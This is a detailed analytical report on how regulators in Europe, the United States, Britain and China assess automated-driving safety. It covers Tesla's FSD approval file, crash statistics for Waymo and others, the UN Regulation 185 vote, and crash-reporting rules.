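GM and Ford restrict hands-free driving to roads they have mapped and use an infrared camera to check the driver's gaze. Mapping lets them inspect a road before allowing the system on it, though a map can't show a lorry that broke down ten minutes ago. In October 2025 GM announced that customers had driven 700 million hands-free miles without a reported crash attributed to Super Cruise. The word "attributed" weakens this claim considerably, because GM could blame an inattentive driver for a crash even if Super Cruise had steered towards the obstacle. A count of all crashes with the system on would be better evidence.

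Mercedes and BMW had to assure their systems for far fewer conditions, but couldn't rely on a driver watching the road. Mercedes's Drive Pilot reaches its top speed only behind another vehicle, and the car has backup steering and braking to keep control after a fault. BMW's system works in slow traffic, including in the dark. Neither system has become common. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it updated in early 2026, and the German press reported that BMW would drop its system from the updated 7 Series.

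In China, the two models with conditional Level 3 approval are similarly limited. Changan's system works in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and Arcfox's works on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h.

Chinese Level 2 systems cover a wide range of roads and cars. XPeng uses an end-to-end model on city streets, and in 2025 BYD began fitting its God's Eye system to most of its range, including very cheap cars. God's Eye comes in three versions with different sensors, so a single crash rate for God's Eye would mix three products. Huawei sells its driving system to several carmakers, which divides the safety case between companies, because Huawei knows the software while the carmaker knows the brakes and the customers. For example, someone has to check that Huawei's warnings are loud enough in each carmaker's cabins.

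### Tesla's European file

Tesla doesn't restrict Full Self-Driving (FSD) to mapped roads, so it relies heavily on frequent updates and data from customers' cars. Each update can change the driver's behaviour as well as the software's. In December 2025 Elon Musk said the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. A safety case for that change would need to show that the software can recognise several seconds ahead when it will need the driver's help.

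Europe has made Tesla show regulators its evidence before release. According to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short* (Prior, 2026), the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved FSD first, and 12 of the 27 EU countries backed it by late November. EU-wide approval requires 15 countries with 65% of the population. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote could come on 15 December, and Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Germany's transport minister wanted fast approval.

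Tesla's public evidence for Europe is limited. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of the company's "evidence dashboard". The dashboard compares cars that Tesla's professional engineers drove with FSD against ordinary owners' cars. The FSD sample covers tens or hundreds of thousands of miles. If manual drivers had a serious collision every 700,000 miles, they would be expected to have fewer than one in 300,000 miles, so the sample is too small to show that FSD prevents such collisions. Tesla instead used horn honking, indicator use and hard braking as substitutes for collisions. Hard braking has some connection to danger, but a driver who honks may be preventing a crash. Tesla states in the dashboard's fine print that the results aren't "causal estimates".

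Professional drivers are also the wrong people to test, because the safety case is about how owners behave after a year with the system, and people whose job is to supervise it can't show that.

The RDW has seen more than the dashboard shows, but Popa reported that Tesla asked to keep its European safety file confidential. According to The News International, emails show that Tesla disputed a €365,000 invoice from the RDW, which then proposed a less thorough review. The RDW says it evaluates all manufacturers "objectively and independently". Publishing the test results would address doubts about the review better than that statement does.

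Outside pressure may have helped reduce the margin by which Tesla's FSD can exceed the speed limit. Regulation 171 bars systems from letting drivers set a standing margin above the limit. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject FSD's speed margin. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) then reported that the RDW had approved the cut at Tesla's request. On a 50 km/h street, this lowered the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 27 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 15 metres from 55 km/h, excluding reaction time.

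### Seven times fewer collisions?

In the United States, Tesla has data from far more miles. In late 2025 it reported about 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with a national average of about 700,000. It counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

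Tesla has a reasonable case. Under the five-second rule, it can't exclude a crash just because the software switched off at the last moment. Tesla also counts crashes regardless of fault, and its sample is large enough that chance can't explain a sevenfold difference. The system should also be judged with a driver watching, because that is how it is sold.

The national average is a poor benchmark for Tesla's figure. It includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking, and it comes from samples of police reports, while Tesla's figure comes from the cars' own data. Teslas driven manually are a fairer benchmark, but they are driven on a different mix of roads. Suppose Teslas have one major collision per million miles on city streets and one per 4 million on motorways, whether FSD is on or off. If owners do 70% of their manual driving in cities but only 30% of their FSD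 driving there, manual driving would average 1.3 million miles per collision and FSD 2.1 million, so FSD would look 1.6 times safer despite having no effect.

Drivers also choose when to switch the system off. Suppose FSD and manual driving each cover 100 million miles and would each have 20 collisions. In four of the FSD cases, the driver sees the danger and takes over six seconds before a crash that happens anyway. Those four are then counted as manual, leaving 16 collisions for FSD and 24 for manual driving. Combined with the difference in roads, this would make FSD look almost two and a half times safer.

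These effects don't add up to seven with my invented figures, and newer cars and more careful owners might or might not explain the rest. Tesla could narrow the question by publishing collisions and miles by road type, weather, car model and driver age, and by repeating the count with a 30-second window. Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and driver together, so it couldn't show how the software would do alone in Tesla's driverless Cybercab. NHTSA began examining that car's certification in September (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

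### What American investigators have found

NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社), describes 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six, the Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but running a red light is a specific fault that engineers can reproduce and test. It also leaves a supervising driver little time to intervene, because the car may appear to be slowing normally until it fails to stop.

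Individual crashes are harder to interpret. In June 2026 a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident, and the driver told deputies that driver assistance was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) described a death in which the driver had overridden the software. The system may still have contributed to a crash even if the driver overrode it. Under Regulation 171, for example, pressing the accelerator overrides speed control while the car may go on steering, and a driver could lose track of which tasks the car is handling. Investigators need the pedal, steering and warning records to determine whether the driver was confused or reckless.

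In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. NHTSA upgraded its investigation in January 2025, covering about 129,000 cars. The agency found that, to prevent false alarms, the cruise control didn't respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above. This design choice is defensible only if the driver is watching the road. At 70 mph, a driver who looks away for five seconds travels 156 metres without anyone looking for a stopped car.

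### The Xiaomi crash and China's new standard

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, under the driver's supervision, when it approached a lane closed for roadworks. According to Xiaomi, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. Two to four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three students.

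At 116 km/h a car covers 64 metres in two seconds, and it needs 65 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the warning came two seconds before impact, a driver who braked fully and immediately would have almost stopped by the point of impact. A driver who took a second and a half to react would have needed 113 metres. Xiaomi's log also includes a hands-off-the-wheel warning about eight minutes earlier, so the car was monitoring the driver. Better monitoring might have helped the driver notice the roadworks sooner, but it couldn't have made the system detect them earlier. The company needed evidence that the system recognised closed lanes from far enough away, or a rule that prevented its use in roadworks.

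That September, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their software. China's market regulator had found that the system might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations.

China has since issued a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new cars there have such systems and more than 30% have the navigation-assisted kind. 孙's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, lists frequent crashes from driver misuse, uneven products and unclear system limits among the reasons for the standard.

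The standard sets separate requirements for single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and covers user training and data recording. Authorities will assess cars through track tests, road tests and document reviews, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). China's industry ministry says the rules on operating conditions and driver monitoring are more detailed than Regulation 171's, and that the standard adds track scenarios and conditions for passing them, according to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Fixed pass conditions make it easier to compare makers, provided testers keep some versions of each scenario hidden from developers.

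Cars already on sale may have until February 2029 to comply, if the final standard kept the transition periods in an April draft. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* describes that draft as giving already approved models 25 months after the effective date and newly submitted models 13 months. China released a separate standard for automated driving systems in August, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

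## What regulators ask for and what they check

An authority that approves driver assistance can rely on the driver to catch some of the software's mistakes. With a driverless car, the authority must either judge the driving or trust the company to judge it. Most authorities that approve vehicles in advance ask for evidence about the driving first. The US federal government mostly doesn't ask for this, although California does.

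| | What the company hands over | Who examines it before launch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case, test evidence, proof of a working safety management system | National approval authority | Not yet in force |
| California | Description of its safety case, data from staged testing | Department of Motor Vehicles, with outside experts if it wants them | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in |
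| US federal law | Nothing about driving, unless the design needs an exemption | Nobody, for driving ability | Performance standard at an early stage |
| EU | Safety documents, management system, test results | National approval authority | In force since 2022 |
| Britain | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally | Government | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 |
| China | Closed-course results and a road-test record | Mainly city authorities | Local permits, with a national standard released in August 2026 |

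### The UN vote of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules voted for two matching texts, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists what a manufacturer needs:

- an audited safety management system that covers the ADS for its whole life
- test environments, including simulators, that meet criteria for credibility
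- a demonstration that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, which the manufacturer sets out in a safety case
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service
- a recorder in each vehicle that stores safety-relevant data

A company might claim, to use an invented figure, that its robotaxi illegally passes no more than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses. Auditors could check that the company has a process for investigating wrong answers from remote staff. The approval authority could ask how closely the simulated buses match real ones, and whether the company's argument has a gap. But the regulation sets no figure that either could use to judge whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough.

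The draft UN rules deliberately rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single "bright-line" metric. This makes sense because checking a limit on deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which no company has before its first launch. The drawback is that authorities can require different levels of safety. Countries that apply a UN regulation normally recognise each other's approvals, so a company could take its safety case to the authority it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

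The text is more specific about what a car may meet on the road. An annex lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question.

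Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News reported in June that the rules would probably take effect in about a month. The United Nations sent the legal notice on 30 July, and countries have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 treaty object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. The agreed guidance on interpreting it may not arrive until March, so the first authorities to use the regulation could be working without it.

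The global technical regulation belongs to a separate 1998 treaty for countries that don't use UN type approval. The United States and China are parties only to that treaty. Both supported the text in June, but the law firm Covington (2026) points out that it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA turns it into a federal rule, which would be slow and might not happen.

### California wants a description

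California rewrote its rules in April 2026 after a year of public comment. A company has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles in each testing phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

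Those distances can expose a very bad system but can't show that a decent one is safe. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 0.1 reported crashes per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without a crash. The department therefore depends much more on the safety case than on the mileage.

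The safety case is mandatory. For driverless testing, the company has to describe its evidence in five areas: functional safety (hazards from faulty electronics), safety of the intended function (hazards when everything works), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department isn't prescribing a standard because no single standard covers all of automated driving. Companies must state which standards and methods they used. The rules also leave "unreasonable risk" undefined, so the department has to decide what level of risk is unreasonable.

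During the consultation, the department made two concessions that weaken the review. First, companies submit a description of how their evidence supports the case, but not all of the evidence. The department said the full set may be "highly technical and voluminous", which is true, but those are the documents in which a reviewer would find a mistake. Second, the department dropped a proposal that companies resubmit the safety case within ten business days of a material change, after companies objected that the meaning of "material" was unclear. Companies now supply the description when they apply for, renew or significantly modify a permit, or when the department asks. A company can retrain its driving model several times between those dates, and the department could ask what had changed only if it knew about the retraining.

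California has also changed what companies must report from testing. They used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated system switched off or the test driver took over. Those counts were a poor measure of safety because a cautious company could easily have more disengagements than a careless one. Under the new rules, companies report failures in which a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably and the test driver has to take over. That is a better measure for problems like a dead sensor. But a car that mistakes smoke for steam hasn't malfunctioned in the usual engineering sense, so a company could argue that a test driver's last-second braking in front of a fire scene doesn't count. The department should state explicitly that companies must report such cases.

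The department does have strong powers after granting a permit. It can limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in. Previously, its choice was closer to all or nothing. Police can send the company a notice when a car commits a moving violation. A company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and must direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. Remote drivers need individual permits, but remote assistants don't, because the department accepted the industry's argument that assistants only give guidance while the car keeps control. In Austin, though, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" just before a Waymo passed a stopped school bus.

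### Washington checks the windscreen wipers

Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. None of the standards tests whether an automated system drives well, so a robotaxi can pass the federal brake test and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. NHTSA acknowledged this gap in June 2026 when it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Covington quotes the agency's explanation that the brake standard does not address whether the brakes "are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario".

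Zoox originally certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal standards. NHTSA investigated, then closed the inquiry when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. It also made the company remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied. A later exemption lets Zoox charge for rides from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. According to NHTSA (2026), it waives parts of eight standards, including those for windscreen wiping, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection.

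To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle's overall safety was at least equal to that of a compliant one. That finding mostly concerns equipment. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted assurance about how the software would drive. NHTSA therefore added conditions that require Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States, and work within "Operational Authorizations" that the agency can widen as the technology matures. NHTSA can also withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

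This exemption is the closest thing to a federal driving permit, and Zoox needs one only because its vehicle lacks manual controls. A company that puts the same software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel needs no exemption, so NHTSA has nothing to attach such conditions to. The agency is also rewriting the standards that block vehicles without manual controls. Each change is sensible; for example, a car with no driver doesn't need to give one a clear view. But together the changes would remove the need for an exemption, and the agency would lose its best means of supervising a company like Zoox from the first ride.

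NHTSA plans to fill the gap with a performance standard for driving. Morrison wants to define "behavioral competencies", each with a test, and finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The transport department's September strategy includes plans for the first step, an advance notice that asks for comments, according to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026). The strategy isn't binding.

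Morrison wants tests objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. Self-certification requires such tests, but they suit brakes better than learned software. If the test used a mannequin that stepped out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, a developer could train on that exact scene until the car passed every time. NHTSA could instead publish the range of speeds, distances and clothing, then choose its own combinations when it checks cars on sale. Manufacturers would be a little less certain of passing, but a pass would be much better evidence that the software can handle the whole range.

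A federal requirement for a safety case is further off. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary review programme proposed under the previous administration. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme too weak. The main bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require NHTSA to write rules for automated vehicles and manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Critics object that NHTSA wouldn't have to approve the case before launch, so the company would in effect judge its own safety, and that the bill would restrict states that want to do more. The first objection seems right to the extent that a safety case nobody has to read gives weak protection, though investigators could at least use it after a crash to see what the company had assumed.

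The bill has moved slowly. Its sponsor introduced it on 5 February, and by mid-June the responsible House committee had no bipartisan agreement on it (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The committee's leaders hoped to attach it to the next highway funding law. In July, Senator Shelley Moore Capito was seeking to extend the existing highway law from 30 September to 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). By mid-September, negotiations over the next law had hit "speed bumps" (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

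Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that would give the transport department two years to write a safety standard for them. A manufacturer would have to use a safety case to show that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. According to Peters and colleagues, the bill would also count remote monitoring of a driverless truck as driving time, so the legal limits on drivers' hours would apply.

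### Europe, Britain and China

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A manufacturer gives a national authority its safety documents, and the authority audits the management system, assesses the simulation tools and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must also report on safety once the vehicles are in use. As first adopted, the regulation allowed approvals only in small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 of one type a year. National governments still decide where the vehicles may operate.

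The EU regulation also gives an example of a target, which the UN text does not. A footnote suggests that a company could consider a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in 250 million miles, compared with one in about 92 million for American drivers in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night would need to go 34 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that they met the limit. Engineers can use the limit when designing a car by dividing it among the possible causes of death, but no authority could check it on the road before approval.

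Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally", judged against a published statement of safety principles. The government was still consulting on those principles in 2026. Each approved vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and services with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator. Ministers planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 and to allow small passenger pilots under separate permits from spring 2026. The local taxi licensing authority must consent to any taxi-like pilot.

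The Act also makes it a crime to give the government false safety information or to withhold information that matters to safety, and managers can go to prison for it. A regulator that relies on a company's own account may never discover that a team left 40 failed tests out of its submission. The risk of prison gives the manager who signs the submission a strong reason to ask whether anything is missing.

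In China, city authorities issue most permits, and they usually let companies remove the human from the car in stages. National trial rules from 2021 require a closed-course test by an approved outside body before a company tests on public roads. To carry passengers in a demonstration service, the company must then complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving in the area, with no traffic violations and no crashes for which its vehicle was responsible. California's minimum for one phase is about 80 times that distance. The big Chinese operators have driven far more than 1,000 kilometres, so the rule mainly affects newcomers and companies expanding into new districts. The rule doesn't count crashes that were someone else's fault, although a careful driver might have avoided some of them.

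For fully driverless taxis, the 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry require at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. A staffing ratio is crude, but an inspector can check it by counting. The national standard China released in August 2026 may make the evidence more consistent from city to city.

### Who can read a safety case?

Aurora's safety case for its driverless trucks had almost 500 claims. A reviewer who spent half a day on each would need about 250 working days, or roughly a year, to check one company's trucks on one route, and by then the software would have changed. Few authorities have the staff to review every claim, so the rest have to choose which ones to read. American newspapers reported in early 2025 that job cuts had removed three of the about seven people in NHTSA's office for automation safety.

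California's motor vehicle department can bring in outside experts, who sign confidentiality agreements. That makes sense, because few governments employ people who can judge a driving simulator. But the field is small and its specialists tend to work for the companies they would be judging, so the department should at least publish which companies its experts have recently worked for. In Europe, manufacturers pay the authority for its work, and this can also influence the review, as Tesla's dispute with the Dutch authority over the invoice suggests.

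Access to data may matter even more than expertise. In the invented school bus case, the company could accurately report to California that the rule against passing an extended stop arm fails 1 time in 20. A reviewer would need the individual test results, or a chance to run new tests, to find out that the rule fails far more often in scenes the car can't interpret. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep test results private, but a reviewer could look at them on the company's premises without taking copies.

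The worst outcome is that everyone treats the safety case as the safety work. This happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". BAE Systems, the contractor for the first two stages, had left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed over its work. An independent adviser had also been involved. The authority that should have challenged the case was also the customer that wanted it finished.

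A car regulator may work for a government that has promised to attract robotaxi companies, even though it isn't their customer. The Nimrod case also suggests a simple first check: counting the open hazards before reading any of the argument. A small team could then pick the ten claims whose failure would kill the most people, ask for the raw results behind each, and run a few dozen scenarios of its own that the developer has never seen. The team wouldn't need an expert in neural networks to ask, for example, how often remote staff gave the wrong answer in recorded scenes with school buses.

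## Monitoring crash rates, incidents and recalls after release

Before a company launches a driverless service, it predicts how often the cars will crash and makes assumptions, for example that remote staff will recognise a school bus with its signals on. Crash counts after launch can prove the prediction wrong, but they build up slowly. An incident that hurts nobody can expose a false assumption much sooner, if someone notices it.

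### What counts as a reportable crash

American companies report crashes to NHTSA under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order applies if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road.

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deployment or a tow-away | The same, except for tow-aways |
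| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and cheaper ones if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Nothing |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even if it hasn't confirmed the details. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

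Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a minor crash with damage below $1,000 if another vehicle ran into theirs, so a fall in reports after that date may only reflect the rule change. They don't have to report mileage either, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes than another may simply have driven many more miles. The agency adds that some makers of Level 2 cars learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, so a carmaker whose cars send back detailed data can look worse than one whose cars don't.

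Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need these items to connect a crash with a claim in the safety case.

The order's largest gap is that it counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus or drives into a coned-off lane without touching anything. NHTSA can still investigate if it learns of the incident another way. The agency opened its first school bus investigation of Waymo because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

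### Warnings that come before a crash

Companies that follow UL 4600 track safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures something that a claim in the safety case depends on, and has a threshold beyond which the company must stop relying on the claim. Total miles driven is not one, because no total would contradict a claim.

In a hypothetical example, a company claims that its robotaxis illegally pass no more than 1 in 10,000 stopped school buses. If the fleet meets 20,000 of them a week, it should average at most two illegal passes a week, though three or four will sometimes happen by chance. The company might set an alarm to go off at six or more in a week, which would happen about one week in 60 if the fleet were exactly at the limit. If a software update tripled the rate from that limit, the alarm would go off in more than half of all weeks, with a 91% chance of going off at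 least once in the first three.

An indicator for a lower claim can give an earlier warning. In the invented safety case, only one in 20 wrong answers from remote staff led to an illegal pass, because the rule about stop arms prevented the others. A company that counted wrong answers would have 20 times as many events to learn from as one that counted only illegal passes.

The count also has to come from a source other than the software being checked. If the car's perception system fails to detect a school bus's stop arm, a log based on that system will miss the illegal pass, but cameras on the bus would record it.

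Waymo has described something close to a working indicator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and traced the cause, in October 2025. The filing doesn't include a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether an alarm prompted the analysis or someone happened to notice the rise.

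### 64 crashes in 50 million miles

Crash reports need a lot of cleaning before anyone can compare them with human driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurers' research institute IIHS, does this with reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024.

They first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then dropped incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place. This second step eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

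Most of those crashes were too minor to compare with police records. Drivers generally have to report a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a set amount, often $1,000, and many don't report even then. The researchers therefore read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. About 22% of the crashes qualified or might have: 89 involving Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

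Only Waymo had supplied its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened over about 50 million miles with no human driver, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. IIHS puts that rate 68% below the rate for human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. This implies a human rate of about 4 crashes per million miles.

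Luck could explain some of that difference, but not all of it. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. A true average of 49.3 crashes would produce 64 or more 2.5% of the time, and a true average of 81.7 would produce 64 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Over 50 million miles, those averages give a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles, or 59% to 75% below the human rate.

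The interval doesn't account for errors of judgement. But even if the researchers had wrongly left out as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the rate would double to 2.56 and still be 36% below the human rate. The comparison may also understate Waymo's advantage, because the human figure covers only crashes that people reported, while the Waymo figure covers crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

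The study also helps explain why Jang had earlier found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit about eight times for every time they hit someone. The ratio is high mainly because they so rarely hit the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Without these rates, Jang's ratio might suggest that automated vehicles brake in ways other drivers can't predict.

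Reading every account by hand worked for 736 crashes, but Teoh and colleagues call the method "unsustainable" as fleets grow. They want better national data on crashes and mileage so researchers can detect a decline in safety as it happens.

### Austin, San Francisco and Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That is roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The table shows these results alongside those from IIHS.

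| City | IIHS: crashes people would report to police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | Not covered | 87% lower |
| All | 68% lower | 82% lower |

Austin's 4% is almost meaningless, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. To use invented numbers, if its cars had two crashes where human drivers would have averaged 1.92, their crash rate would be 4% higher. One fewer crash would put it 48% below the human rate, and one more would put it 56% above. The 95% interval for two crashes runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, so its later figure is much more informative, though it measures a different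 kind of crash.

The San Francisco results, 35% and 90%, are harder to explain because both rest on a lot of driving. The two analyses cover different years and different crashes. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. Its human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the one for Phoenix. The weighting is sensible, but the two results differ too much for either to be quoted alone as Waymo's record in the city.

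The overall reduction is better supported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Jang pointed out that many of Waymo's cars are empty, which also reduces injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is 82% lower. This answers Jang's point well, and the airbag figures need no correction for unreported crashes.

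The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers. In the earlier invented example about safety targets, attentive and sober drivers crashed 31% less often than average. If the same were true here, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 74% below that of attentive and sober drivers.

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched. If a Waymo braked sharply and two cars behind it collided with each other, NHTSA would want a report, but the crash wouldn't appear in the comparison. The human benchmarks also cover only surface streets, so the 82% is not evidence about freeways.

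The total also combines every software version since the service began. If a new version had twice the injury rate and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the headline figure would still be 82%. A cumulative average is a good way to judge the whole programme, but a company needs separate figures for each release to tell whether the latest is worse.

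### Three deaths that might have happened

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year Kalra and Paddock used. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, in slightly fewer fatal crashes because some crashes kill more than one person. This is a rough estimate, since the national rate includes rural highways and Waymo mostly drives in cities.

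Under the formula for test miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to claim a lower death rate than human drivers with 95% confidence. Waymo was just short of that mileage in June, and its cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

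With one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles through March, so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it could reach 435 million in spring 2027, though any further fatal crash would delay that date.

Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. It reports deaths and serious injuries together, and had about three crashes involving either, where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% interval for that reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo's count may rise later, because it classes a crash as unknown until it gets the police report.

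Deaths and serious injuries mostly come from the same kinds of violent impact, so Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile on city streets. Death counts alone can't yet show this. A rare failure could also change the result quickly, such as a car driving at speed into a lane where people were repairing the road.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

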